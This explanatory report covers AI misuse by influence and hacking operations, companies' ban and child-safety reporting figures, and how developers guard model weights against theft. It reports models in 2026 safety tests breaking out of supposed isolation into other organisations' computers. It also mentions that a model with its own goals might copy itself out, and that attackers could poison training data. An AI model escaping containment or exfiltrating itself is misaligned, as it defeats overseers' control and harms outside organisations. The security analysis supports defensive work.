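The companies have often said that AI mostly helps abusers do familiar things faster. OpenAI said both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". In an earlier case involving phishing and malicious code, OpenAI judged that the users gained speed and better translation "rather than new offensive capability".

For influence operations, the evidence mostly supports this. Nimmo told NPR that AI does not solve the main problem of distribution, which is getting material in front of people in a way that seems credible (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI's February 2026 report describes something close to an experiment. A content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, had ChatGPT write batches of posts for many different accounts. Some posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same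 batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the posting account's popularity probably mattered more than the writing.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thinks the Iranian case went further. He told NPR that AI was valuable to the operators "above and beyond just being a shortcut", because it produced English that legitimate outlets would publish. He said a similar Iranian operation would have struggled a lot more a few years earlier. Better writing can therefore help with distribution when an editor decides what gets published.

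The claim is least convincing for cyberattacks, where speed matters more than it does in propaganda. Posting more comments achieves nothing if nobody reads them, whereas an intruder who can test 30 organisations at once needs only one of them to have a weak point. Few of the techniques are new, and the spies in Anthropic's 2025 case relied mostly on existing hacking tools. But an attacker who used to lack the skill or staff for a job and can now do it has gained a new capability.

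Outsiders have described further cases from 2026. Russian-speaking criminals used Cursor, an AI coding assistant, to break into a Belgian chemical company and six other firms, according to Gambit Security data cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. Another attacker used Claude agents and an AI security-testing tool called ARTEX against South Korean banks. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers found the attacker had left records of the Claude sessions in folders anyone could open.

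### What case reports leave out

Threat reports cover only the abusers whom a company caught and chose to write about. The earliest "Bogus Bylines" article appeared in July 2025, so that campaign had been running for more than a year when OpenAI exposed it. Nobody knows how many others are still running. The abusers in the reports are probably also more careless than those who haven't been caught. Linvill points out that the "Dark Clark" operators had ChatGPT write their reports to save work, and that this helped get them caught. A more disciplined group could write its own reports, or use a model on its own computers. This may be one reason why AI seems to do only routine office work in so many of the cases.

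Reports that rely on the abusers' own words can also mislead because people exaggerate to their bosses. OpenAI warns that the "Dark Clark" operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, which makes it harder to tell who they were. They claimed to be behind stunts that others had already linked to Politology, a successor to the influence network of the late Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. One was a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, treats this overlap as a possible connection, but the operators may have falsely claimed Politology's work too. OpenAI could not determine whether one organisation was behind both.

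*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* also criticises the Breakout Scale itself, arguing that it suits operations that try to go viral but is less suited to those that don't depend on wide exposure. Fake accounts that bully one dissident into silence might never leave Category 1, even though they did exactly what their operators wanted. OpenAI partly allows for this in its reports. It called the Burke Institute significant, despite its small audience, because the operators had built a credible-looking institution. In another case, OpenAI rated only the public side of an operation and said it had too little evidence to judge the covert side.

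It is hard to tell from a threat report whether a ban did any good. In 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to OpenAI, the wider effort employed at least hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts, and ran Chinese models on its own machines. Other groups come back. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that was trying to use OpenAI's models again a year after the company had exposed it. Outside investigators found in July 2026 that Politology was paying for both ChatGPT and Claude, so if it had lost access to one, it might have had to do little more than rewrite some prompts.

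Publishing the details of an operation may hurt it more than closing its accounts does, because its operators can open a new ChatGPT account in minutes but need a year to create a fake journalist with a year of published articles. After the October report, Middle East Monitor took down the fake authors' pages. But the Daily Kos posts were still up when NPR published its story, and the Burke Institute's website was still online two days after OpenAI exposed it, with the migration article now credited to one of its real authors.

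## What do published figures on bans, appeals and reports show?

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about eight times as many as in the previous six months, and has not explained the increase. The abusers in its threat reports are a tiny part of that total, and Anthropic says those cases "aren't typical misuse". Child-safety reports and government requests for user data have also risen steeply. All these totals depend partly on how many people use the product, how hard the company looks and what it counts, so they don't measure how much abuse there is.

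### Why did Anthropic's bans jump?

Anthropic's published figures go back to the second half of 2024. The last two columns below are calculations from its rounded numbers.

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 3% |
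| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% |

In August 2025, Anthropic described bans as a response to breaches of its usage policy. By January 2026, it had added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries can use Claude, so someone who had merely signed up from the wrong country could add to the total. This wider definition may help explain why bans doubled during 2025. It can't explain why they then rose eightfold, because the January page, which reported 1.45 million bans, already used the wider wording.

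Growth probably explains more of the rise in bans. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Bans rose about 17-fold over the same period. Revenue is only a rough measure of growth in users, though, because one large business can pay more than thousands of individual subscribers, and free accounts pay nothing. Bans also fell by more than a third in early 2025, when use of Claude is unlikely to have fallen, which suggests that the totals depend partly on when Anthropic carries out large sweeps.

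Anthropic stepped up enforcement in 2026 only in August and September, after the jump. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports this from the company's stock-market filing, in which Anthropic also estimates that customers who broke its rules supplied 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Revenue for those months was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), so those customers paid Anthropic roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Rule-breaking in this broad sense is evidently much more common than the dangerous requests that the strictest classifiers look for.

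The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), noted that Anthropic had not broken the bans down by reason. It suggested that many of the accounts belonged to black-market sellers or to people in unsupported regions. This is plausible, but the number of appeals per 100 bans hardly changed. If nearly all the extra bans had affected accounts that sellers opened in bulk, appeals should have grown much more slowly than bans, since few people would write an appeal for each of a thousand throwaway accounts. Either the sellers automated their appeals too, or the new bans also affected a great many ordinary users.

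### How many bans were mistakes?

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and restored 1,700 accounts. Critics have complained that 99.88% of the banned accounts stayed closed. That percentage is correct, but it compares restored accounts with all bans, and at least 96% of the banned accounts never had an appeal for Anthropic to consider. It gives a spammer who opens another account instead of appealing the same weight as a programmer who has lost months of work.

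The share of appeals rejected is a fairer measure. Anthropic turned down about 97% of appeals in late 2025 and 89% in early 2026. These rates are still high, but they don't show that the refusals were wrong, because scammers can appeal too. 新智元 assumes, without offering evidence, that most people who appeal are serious users.

The rise in the share of appeals that succeeded, from 3% to 11%, is hard to interpret. Anthropic may have banned a larger share of people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more careful or more lenient. Perhaps more of the people who appealed were paying customers who could prove what they used Claude for. One faulty sweep that Anthropic later reversed would also raise the rate. Whatever the cause, the number of mistaken bans has almost certainly grown, because there were eight times as many bans and the error rate would have had to fall by seven-eighths to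 keep that number level.

The figures give a rough range for the number of mistaken bans. If every overturned ban was a mistake and every other ban was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, or 0.4% of the total. If bans that weren't appealed were mistaken as often as appealed bans were overturned, the number was about 1.2 million. The true number is probably between these, since innocent people have more reason to appeal but some will give up. It could be above 1.2 million if reviewers reject many good appeals.

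Users' stories suggest that appeals might fail even when a ban was a mistake. 新智元 describes a developer whose paid account stopped working on 3 October 2026. The reply to the developer's first appeal mentioned a breach of the usage policy but no particular rule, and the reply to the second said only that the decision was final. Another user reported losing an account 15 minutes after opening it, before sending any messages. Nobody has verified these stories, and people who deserved their bans also complain. But users who don't know what they are supposed to have done can't send the evidence that would clear them, so a low success rate is partly a result of how the appeals work.

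### Reports of child abuse material

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) passes companies' reports on to the police. Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) gives OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives those for 2026.

| OpenAI, first half of | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
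|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Reports rose almost 80-fold in a year, but pieces of content rose only 23-fold, because the average report contained more than three pieces in 2024 and one in 2025. The count of pieces also includes duplicates. OpenAI says it may report the same file several times if it turns up in different accounts, and that it files extra reports when it learns more about a very serious case.

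Ars Technica reported that OpenAI attributed the increase to a greater capacity to review material, more features that let people upload images, and more users. The effects of these changes multiply, so if a company's users quadruple, the share who upload images doubles, and its systems catch twice the share of illegal material, reports will rise 16-fold even if uploaders are no more likely to be abusers than before. The 2025 figure also predates OpenAI's September 2025 release of its video app, Sora, so the 2026 figure may cover a kind of product that the earlier ones did not.

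Anthropic's numbers are much smaller. It reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, then 613 and 5,005 in the next two half-years. For the first half of 2026, it counted reports instead of pieces of content, and filed 15,079. It found most of these, 12,614, by matching uploads against known images. Its classifier for new images found another 2,018, and 193 concerned other dangers such as grooming or trafficking. These categories add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the gap.

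This breakdown shows that most of the increase must have come from something other than Anthropic's new classifiers, such as more uploads, wider scanning or the change in what Anthropic counts. Anthropic mentioned only matching in its page for early 2025 and added classifiers in the next one. In early 2026, matches to known images alone produced two and a half times as many reports as the number of pieces of content that all methods together had found in the previous half-year.

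### The flood that wasn't

Amazon's reports are the clearest example of why these counts should not be read as a measure of abuse. In July 2025, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 2025 reports. Six months later, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Bloomberg found that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. Amazon had been scanning its training data for known images of real victims. It had also set the scanner to flag loose matches, which by its own account produced "a high percentage of false positives."

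The confusion lasted because NCMEC's form has a single checkbox marked "Generative AI". A company might tick it for an image a model generated, a text prompt asking for one, or an old photograph in a training set. Amazon didn't send NCMEC the files or say where it had found them. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, blames both organisations, but points out that a sentence or two from Amazon at the start would have prevented the misunderstanding.

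NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the 1.5 million AI-related reports it received in 2025, in *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Amazon filed 1.1 million that police could not act on. Among the rest, more than 7,000 involved users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, 30,000 involved attempts to generate it from uploaded images and text prompts, and 145,000 involved people using AI tools to alter existing abuse files. In another 133,000, about 40% of the reports that didn't come from Amazon, NCMEC couldn't tell how AI was involved. An industry group is drafting a standard template for such reports, according to the Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025*.

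### Comparing companies

Meta filed nearly 11 million reports with NCMEC in 2025 and xAI filed over 135,000, according to Senator Grassley's office (*Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, 2026). Meta's total doesn't separate its chatbot from Facebook and Instagram. Google publishes its own totals but doesn't say what share is AI-related, according to Ars Technica. MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material* names Microsoft as another company that reports to NCMEC but gives no separate count for it. The number of reports is therefore a poor basis for ranking these companies' AI products.

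The number is also a poor measure of whether the reports help anyone. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* found that more than half of xAI's reports in 2025 lacked enough information to show where the offence had happened. Without a location, NCMEC can't send a report to the right local police force. xAI told the Senate that it had since added internet addresses and session data, and NCMEC confirmed that xAI's reports improved in early 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* quotes NCMEC as writing that, by August, all eight companies Grassley had questioned had taken "substantive measures" to fix their reports.

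A company can also be criticized when its count falls. Senator Blackburn's office (2025) called it "deeply troubling" that the social network X had filed 686,176 reports in 2024, down 21% from the year before. The fall might have meant less abuse or worse detection. If politicians assume worse detection, companies have a reason to report anything doubtful, which is how Amazon came to overwhelm NCMEC with useless reports.

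### Requests from governments

Governments also ask AI companies for information about users. OpenAI publishes how often it complied in the second half of 2025, and its transparency page gives the number of requests for the following six months.

| Type of request to OpenAI | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
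| Non-content (names, email addresses, payments) | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content (prompts, replies, files) | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

Requests for content doubled, and the other two kinds nearly tripled. The numbers are still tiny for a service as large as ChatGPT, which suggests that police rarely obtain chat logs this way. OpenAI handed over data for 83% of the content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests, perhaps because it did not think the danger in the others was serious enough.

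The table covers only requests from officials, so it omits cases in which OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative. OpenAI decided against doing so before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Such referrals matter more than officials' requests to users who worry about someone reading their conversations.

American national security requests are even less visible, because the law lets companies publish only ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025. Anthropic, which publishes its range after a one-year delay, received between 0 and 99 in 2024.

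### Which figures would help

The most useful addition to these figures would be a breakdown of bans by reason. If 11 million of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans were for fake sign-ups or being in an unsupported country, the total would have little to do with dangerous misuse. If 100,000 were for attempted cyberattacks, that would be alarming. OpenAI's transparency page doesn't even include the total number of bans.

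EU law already requires something close to this. Companies must fill in standard tables that sort their actions by type of violation, method of detection and penalty. But the tables are easy to misread, as OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains. OpenAI enters warnings as suspensions, so the total overstates how many people it locked out. It also counts two actions if it removes a post and closes the account behind it. The services it lists include ChatGPT and Sora but not the API. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025, and includes web links that its search provider blocked. Readers therefore can't use either company's EU tables to explain its worldwide totals.

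Anthropic could estimate its false-positive rate with little effort by having experienced staff review again 1,000 bans picked at random, including ones that nobody appealed. If 30 turned out to be mistakes, the rate would be about 3%, give or take one percentage point, or roughly 230,000 to 460,000 wrongful bans in six months. That range is much narrower than the appeals allow. An outside reviewer would make the result more convincing, but users' privacy would complicate this.

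The sooner a company bans an abusive account, the less harm the account can do. OpenAI's EU tables include the median time the company takes to act on a notice, but that figure leaves out the time between the first abusive request and the notice, which may be long.

Companies could also estimate how many banned users come back. Anthropic warns investors that some return through replacement accounts, and a person who has ten accounts banned adds ten to the total. The 11.4 million bans could therefore involve far fewer people, and a rising total could mean that bans are failing to keep the same people out.

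## How do developers protect their models from theft?

Developers keep a model's weights in a few closely monitored places, give few people access to them, and limit how fast data can leave. These measures probably keep out most criminals, but probably not a leading intelligence service that had made the theft a priority. RAND (2024) judged that nobody could yet achieve the security needed to stop such a service. The engineers now working on it are aiming for 2028 or 2029.

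### What a thief would want

The weights are the obvious target because they are expensive to train but cost little to use. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, or basic design, but might work it out from the weights. A leak is permanent because nobody can recall a file that strangers have copied. RAND counts at least one such leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time, citing reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

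Training methods are valuable too. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, someone who stole two years' worth of methods could match an older model with an eighth of the computing power.

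Other thieves might want source code or customer data. Source code can reveal training methods and weak points in the developer's security, and customer data can include companies' files and people's private conversations. An intruder might also tamper with a model instead of copying it, for example by planting a hidden behaviour to trigger later.

### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them, though not necessarily against AI companies. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a software flaw or tricking someone into giving up a password. Others don't require hacking, such as bribing an engineer, applying for a job at the company, tampering with equipment before it is delivered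 or slipping into the building. The most extreme methods on the list are armed break-ins and military takeovers.

A thief needs only one of these routes to work, so a developer might guard its main copy of the weights perfectly and still have the model stolen from a forgotten backup.

RAND sorts attackers into five groups by their skill and resources, and defines each security level by the attackers a system could probably stop.

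| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical defences added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Limited access, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption in storage and transit, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Central storage, software that prevents copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
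| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, extreme limits on suppliers |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The experts consider these measures the minimum, so a company could adopt them all and still have a gap in its security.

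RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what it takes to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Evidence is scarce because, according to many of the national security experts, the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The experts agreed more about the danger from insiders. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

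### How the main defences work

A developer has to guard every copy of a model's weights, so it starts by keeping few copies and storing them on central servers, never on laptops. Most staff don't need direct access to the weights. Researchers can usually work through software that lets them question the model but has no command for copying the weights.

Some people still need closer access, and each of them is a risk. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of compromising any given employee through bribery, blackmail or hacking. If 100 employees have access, the chance that the attacker compromises at least one is 63%. With 20 employees, it is 18%. If every use of that access needs a second person's approval, the attacker has to compromise two of the 20, and the chance falls below 2%. The real benefit is smaller if colleagues approve requests out of habit, or if one attack compromises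 several people's computers at once. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with access be cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

In October 2024, Anthropic planned a system that would give staff only temporary access to model weights. According to its policy history page (Anthropic, 2026), staff would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get another employee's approval. The device provides multifactor access, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. Anthropic's Transparency Hub now lists two-party controls and multifactor login among the protections for its models during testing.

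Developers can also limit how fast data leaves their networks, which slows theft because model weights are so large. RAND estimated in 2024 that the largest models took up terabytes of storage. Copying a 2-terabyte model at 100 megabits per second would take about 44 hours, so a thief could finish over a weekend. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 185 days, giving the people watching the network much longer to notice. Anthropic included limits on outgoing data in the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

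A model that serves the public can't have such a slow connection. A hypothetical service that writes a million tokens per second sends out about 32 megabits per second. A thief who took over the entire connection could steal the 2 terabytes in under six days, but customers would notice at once. Hiding the data in 1% of the traffic would take about 19 months. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits do much good and whether a company can impose them without hurting legitimate use. The limits also don't stop someone from walking out with a hard drive, so higher security levels ban personal devices near the storage.

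Ordinary encryption protects the weights while they sit on a disk or travel between machines, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate anything. Confidential computing closes most of this gap. The chip first sends a signed record of its identity and software, so the owner can check that the chip is genuine before sending it the encrypted weights. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read, and encrypts anything sensitive before sending it out. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as an important next step, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe remaining weaknesses in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs don't try to resist someone who physically attacks the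 hardware.

An insider-threat programme combines background checks, staff training and monitoring of who opens which files. One of its better tools is a decoy, such as the fake model weights included in Anthropic's 2024 plan. Employees have no good reason to open a decoy, so an alarm on one is much less likely to be false than an alarm on a file that people use every day.

Developers also have to check their suppliers and the software they install. According to RAND, the break-in at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. Anthropic requires suppliers that hold its data or host its infrastructure to undergo independent security audits.

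### Copying a model by asking it questions

To distil a model, a rival opens ordinary accounts, sends the model a great many questions and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the "student", to write those answers. For each one, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the answer's t-th token, and p is the probability the student assigned to that token given the question and the earlier tokens. The loss is zero only if the student assigned probability 1 to every token. With enough varied examples, the student also improves on questions that were not among them.

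A rival that trains its own model on the answers of a developer's model usually gets an incomplete copy, because the copy learns only from answers to the questions the rival asked. The copy also may not learn to refuse harmful requests, since the rival can leave refusals out of the training examples. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent this copying because the answers are what the developer sells.

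RAND's SL3 measures include a cap on requests from one login. A rival can get around the cap by using more logins. If 10,000 accounts each sent 100 requests a day, they would collect 30 million answers in a month, and no single account would look unusual. The developer has to spot that the accounts belong together, much as it does with an influence operation. It can also withhold the probabilities that the model gave to alternative words. Some APIs provide these, and a student model learns more from them than from the chosen words alone.

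A rival that distils a model may have paid for every answer. The developer's complaint is then that the rival broke its terms or lied to get the accounts, not that it hacked a server. The danger to the public depends on what the copied model can do. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation, saying they had not reached potentially harmful levels of ability. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that distillation remains a concern for more capable models.

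### What the companies have promised

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic once promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with two lists, one of what it plans to do itself and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if a careful company paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

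Google DeepMind also ties security to what a model can do, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's levels directly. This table compares the two companies' positions.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's advice to the industry | Google DeepMind's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft | "Security level 2+" |
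| Replace rare experts in creating new ones | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses | Roughly SL4 | No separate level |
| Greatly speed up or automate AI research | Research into stronger security, and close monitoring of internal work | Roughly SL4 | SL3 for speeding it up, SL4 for automating it |

Anthropic's own standard, ASL-3, is weaker than RAND's similarly named SL3 in one important way. SL3 should stop insiders, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from ASL-3, having previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that a weapons disaster would require many people to have an unguarded model, that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. This argument is weak if the thief publishes the weights, because many people would then have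 an unguarded model.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, has raised its recommendation. Until April 2026 it recommended SL2 for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. It now recommends "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, such as background checks and a security team on call around the clock. It doesn't recommend SL3 for models that could help with weapons because it thinks the people they would help most probably aren't skilled enough to steal them. But those people could still get a model if someone else leaked it, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging.

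Google's levels are also only recommendations. The company may accept weaker security if similar models elsewhere have weaker security too, or if it decides the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It says it follows RAND's goals for each level, not the specific measures.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to reduce risks sufficiently before it releases a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also do so during development, which makes sense because someone could steal the model before its release. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its unreleased Astra system might have reached a critical level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time.

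OpenAI has a second document for meeting its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on security. Anthropic also has one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

METR's comparison also includes the frameworks of Meta and xAI. Once Meta releases a model for download, guarding its weights serves no purpose. The same is true of open-weight Chinese models such as Qwen, although their developers still have unreleased models and training methods to protect.

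Outsiders can check what these companies promise more easily than whether they keep the promises. Anthropic publishes reports on its models' risks, with some parts blacked out. It must get an outside review of a report in only two cases: the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the missing parts would keep readers from judging the conclusions, or the trust that oversees the company asks for a review. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its security works. Google is vaguer about outside review. A GovAI staff member's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praises the higher security standard but finds that the company doesn't explain when it would involve outside experts or what it would show them. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the defences in detail would help attackers.

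Whether a developer is keeping its security promises can depend on how they are worded. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that model weights are no safer than the cloud companies that host them, and that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies at those companies but probably could not. A reply from Anthropic's side was that this threat was "out of scope" after the May 2025 change. If so, Anthropic was keeping its promise, but its weights could still be vulnerable to theft through the cloud companies.

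Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind gives itself a RAND level in its framework, so outsiders have to estimate. In 2024, many of RAND's experts believed that AI companies already had many of the recommended measures, especially those for the lower levels. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes and expects that its current protections are strong against "most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. Both companies' stated aims for today's misuse risks seem to lie between SL2 and SL3, but their actual security may fall short of those aims.

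### Preparing to stop a state

In March 2026, a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from AI companies and specialists from government published the draft SL5 standard. The task force thanks Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief for their contributions, which doesn't mean they endorse the standard. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years to spend on one operation.

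One design puts the model's weights in an enclave inside a single building. Only code that staff have tested and signed can run there, and hardware limits how much data can leave. A larger network with no internet connection surrounds the enclave and lets people and AI systems run experiments more freely. Two cleared employees must be present whenever anyone enters the secure areas, and shielding keeps the computers' radio signals from leaking out.

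This would make it hard to train one model in several places. Staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Sending one 2-terabyte update a day over a network would require a connection of about 185 megabits per second, 185 times as fast as the slow connection in the earlier example. A limit strict enough to stop theft would also stop this kind of training. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rules.

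The draft has ten families of controls, adapted from a catalogue that the US government's standards agency maintains. It covers only measures that take years to prepare. A company can change a password rule in an afternoon, but it can't quickly add shielding to a finished data centre or security features to a chip already in production. The task force wants companies to do the slow work now so that they can reach SL5 within six months of deciding they need it.

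Some of the necessary methods don't exist yet. An attacker could hide instructions in the data a company brings in for training, and nobody can reliably detect this when the attacker is skilled. Private companies also can't investigate their employees as thoroughly as governments can. The draft adds that a model with goals of its own might try to copy itself out, which makes the AI a kind of insider, but leaves specific defences against that for later versions.

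The schedule may be too slow. In its roadmap, Anthropic called it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027, at least a year before the SL5 target. In May 2026 it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. It postponed the first phase of its research on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September 2026 so that staff could work on a long list of ordinary improvements, most of which it aims to finish by July 2027. The delay was probably sensible, because an isolated network does little to prevent theft if attackers still have easier ways in.

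### Ideas are harder to guard than files

A limit on outgoing data that delays the theft of a model's weights for six months would let through a ten-kilobyte page of notes on a training method in less than a tenth of a second. An engineer can also remember the method and reveal it in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore extended RAND's framework to cover what they call algorithmic insights. Their version lists 44 ways to lose these insights and defines five levels of protection. The people they consulted thought that even weak attackers could often exploit careless staff, for example by listening to a conference talk.

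Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means each person learns only the part of a project they need. For example, someone who improves the training data might not know how the model's design has changed. The measures at the two lowest levels are mostly good habits that many developers may already have. The third level adds formal rules on which information is sensitive. At the top two levels, a company might have to restrict where its researchers travel and whom they talk to.

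Protecting methods is a much greater burden than guarding weights, because researchers have to know an idea to use it, whereas they can use a model without having a copy of its weights. New ideas also often come from people in different teams comparing notes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably choose strong protection for its weights and much weaker protection for its methods. A state that stole only the methods would still need the chips and data to train its own model.

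### Does strong security cost too much speed?

Google DeepMind argues that stronger protection is sometimes not worth its "costs to innovation". For example, it accepts that states might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but expects that defenders could use AI to adapt if someone stole it. Many of RAND's experts had similar doubts. The most disputed measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would slow work or make it harder for colleagues to cooperate.

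The dispute over strict security depends largely on how much it would reduce the chance of theft. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals, and strict security slows its research by a tenth. It would lose about 1.2 months of its lead each year. If a rival stole its weights and methods, it could lose all six months. Judged only by its effect on the lead, the security is worth having if it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points. A company will reasonably refuse it if it thinks theft is unlikely or expects a determined state to succeed anyway, but should accept it if it expects repeated attempts.

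Companies can limit how much strict security disrupts their work. Good software for using a model without direct access to its weights lets a company restrict that access while most researchers work as before. Thiergart and colleagues also expect the most valuable use of future models to be research inside the company, which an isolated network would disrupt less than it would a public service. They would apply the strictest rules only to models above a chosen level of capability.

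The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the developer would bear only a small part of the harm, so it has reason to spend less on security than the public would want. Competition makes this worse, because each company can point to a rival with weaker protection, as Google's exceptions allow. Anthropic has promised to delay a model that could automate AI research until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only if it has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong protections too. A law that set the same standard for every developer would remove much of the fear of losing to a less careful competitor at home, but not of losing to one in a country that ignored the standard.

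## What went wrong in the security incidents of 2026?

No known incident of 2026 involved the theft of a leading model's weights, but AI companies exposed documents, source code and staff data, mostly through their own mistakes or weaknesses at a supplier. The most serious incidents happened during safety tests, when models that were supposed to have no internet access broke into other organisations' computers. At least two of those organisations did not know about the break-ins until the developer told them.

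### Leaks, a contractor and a hidden recorder

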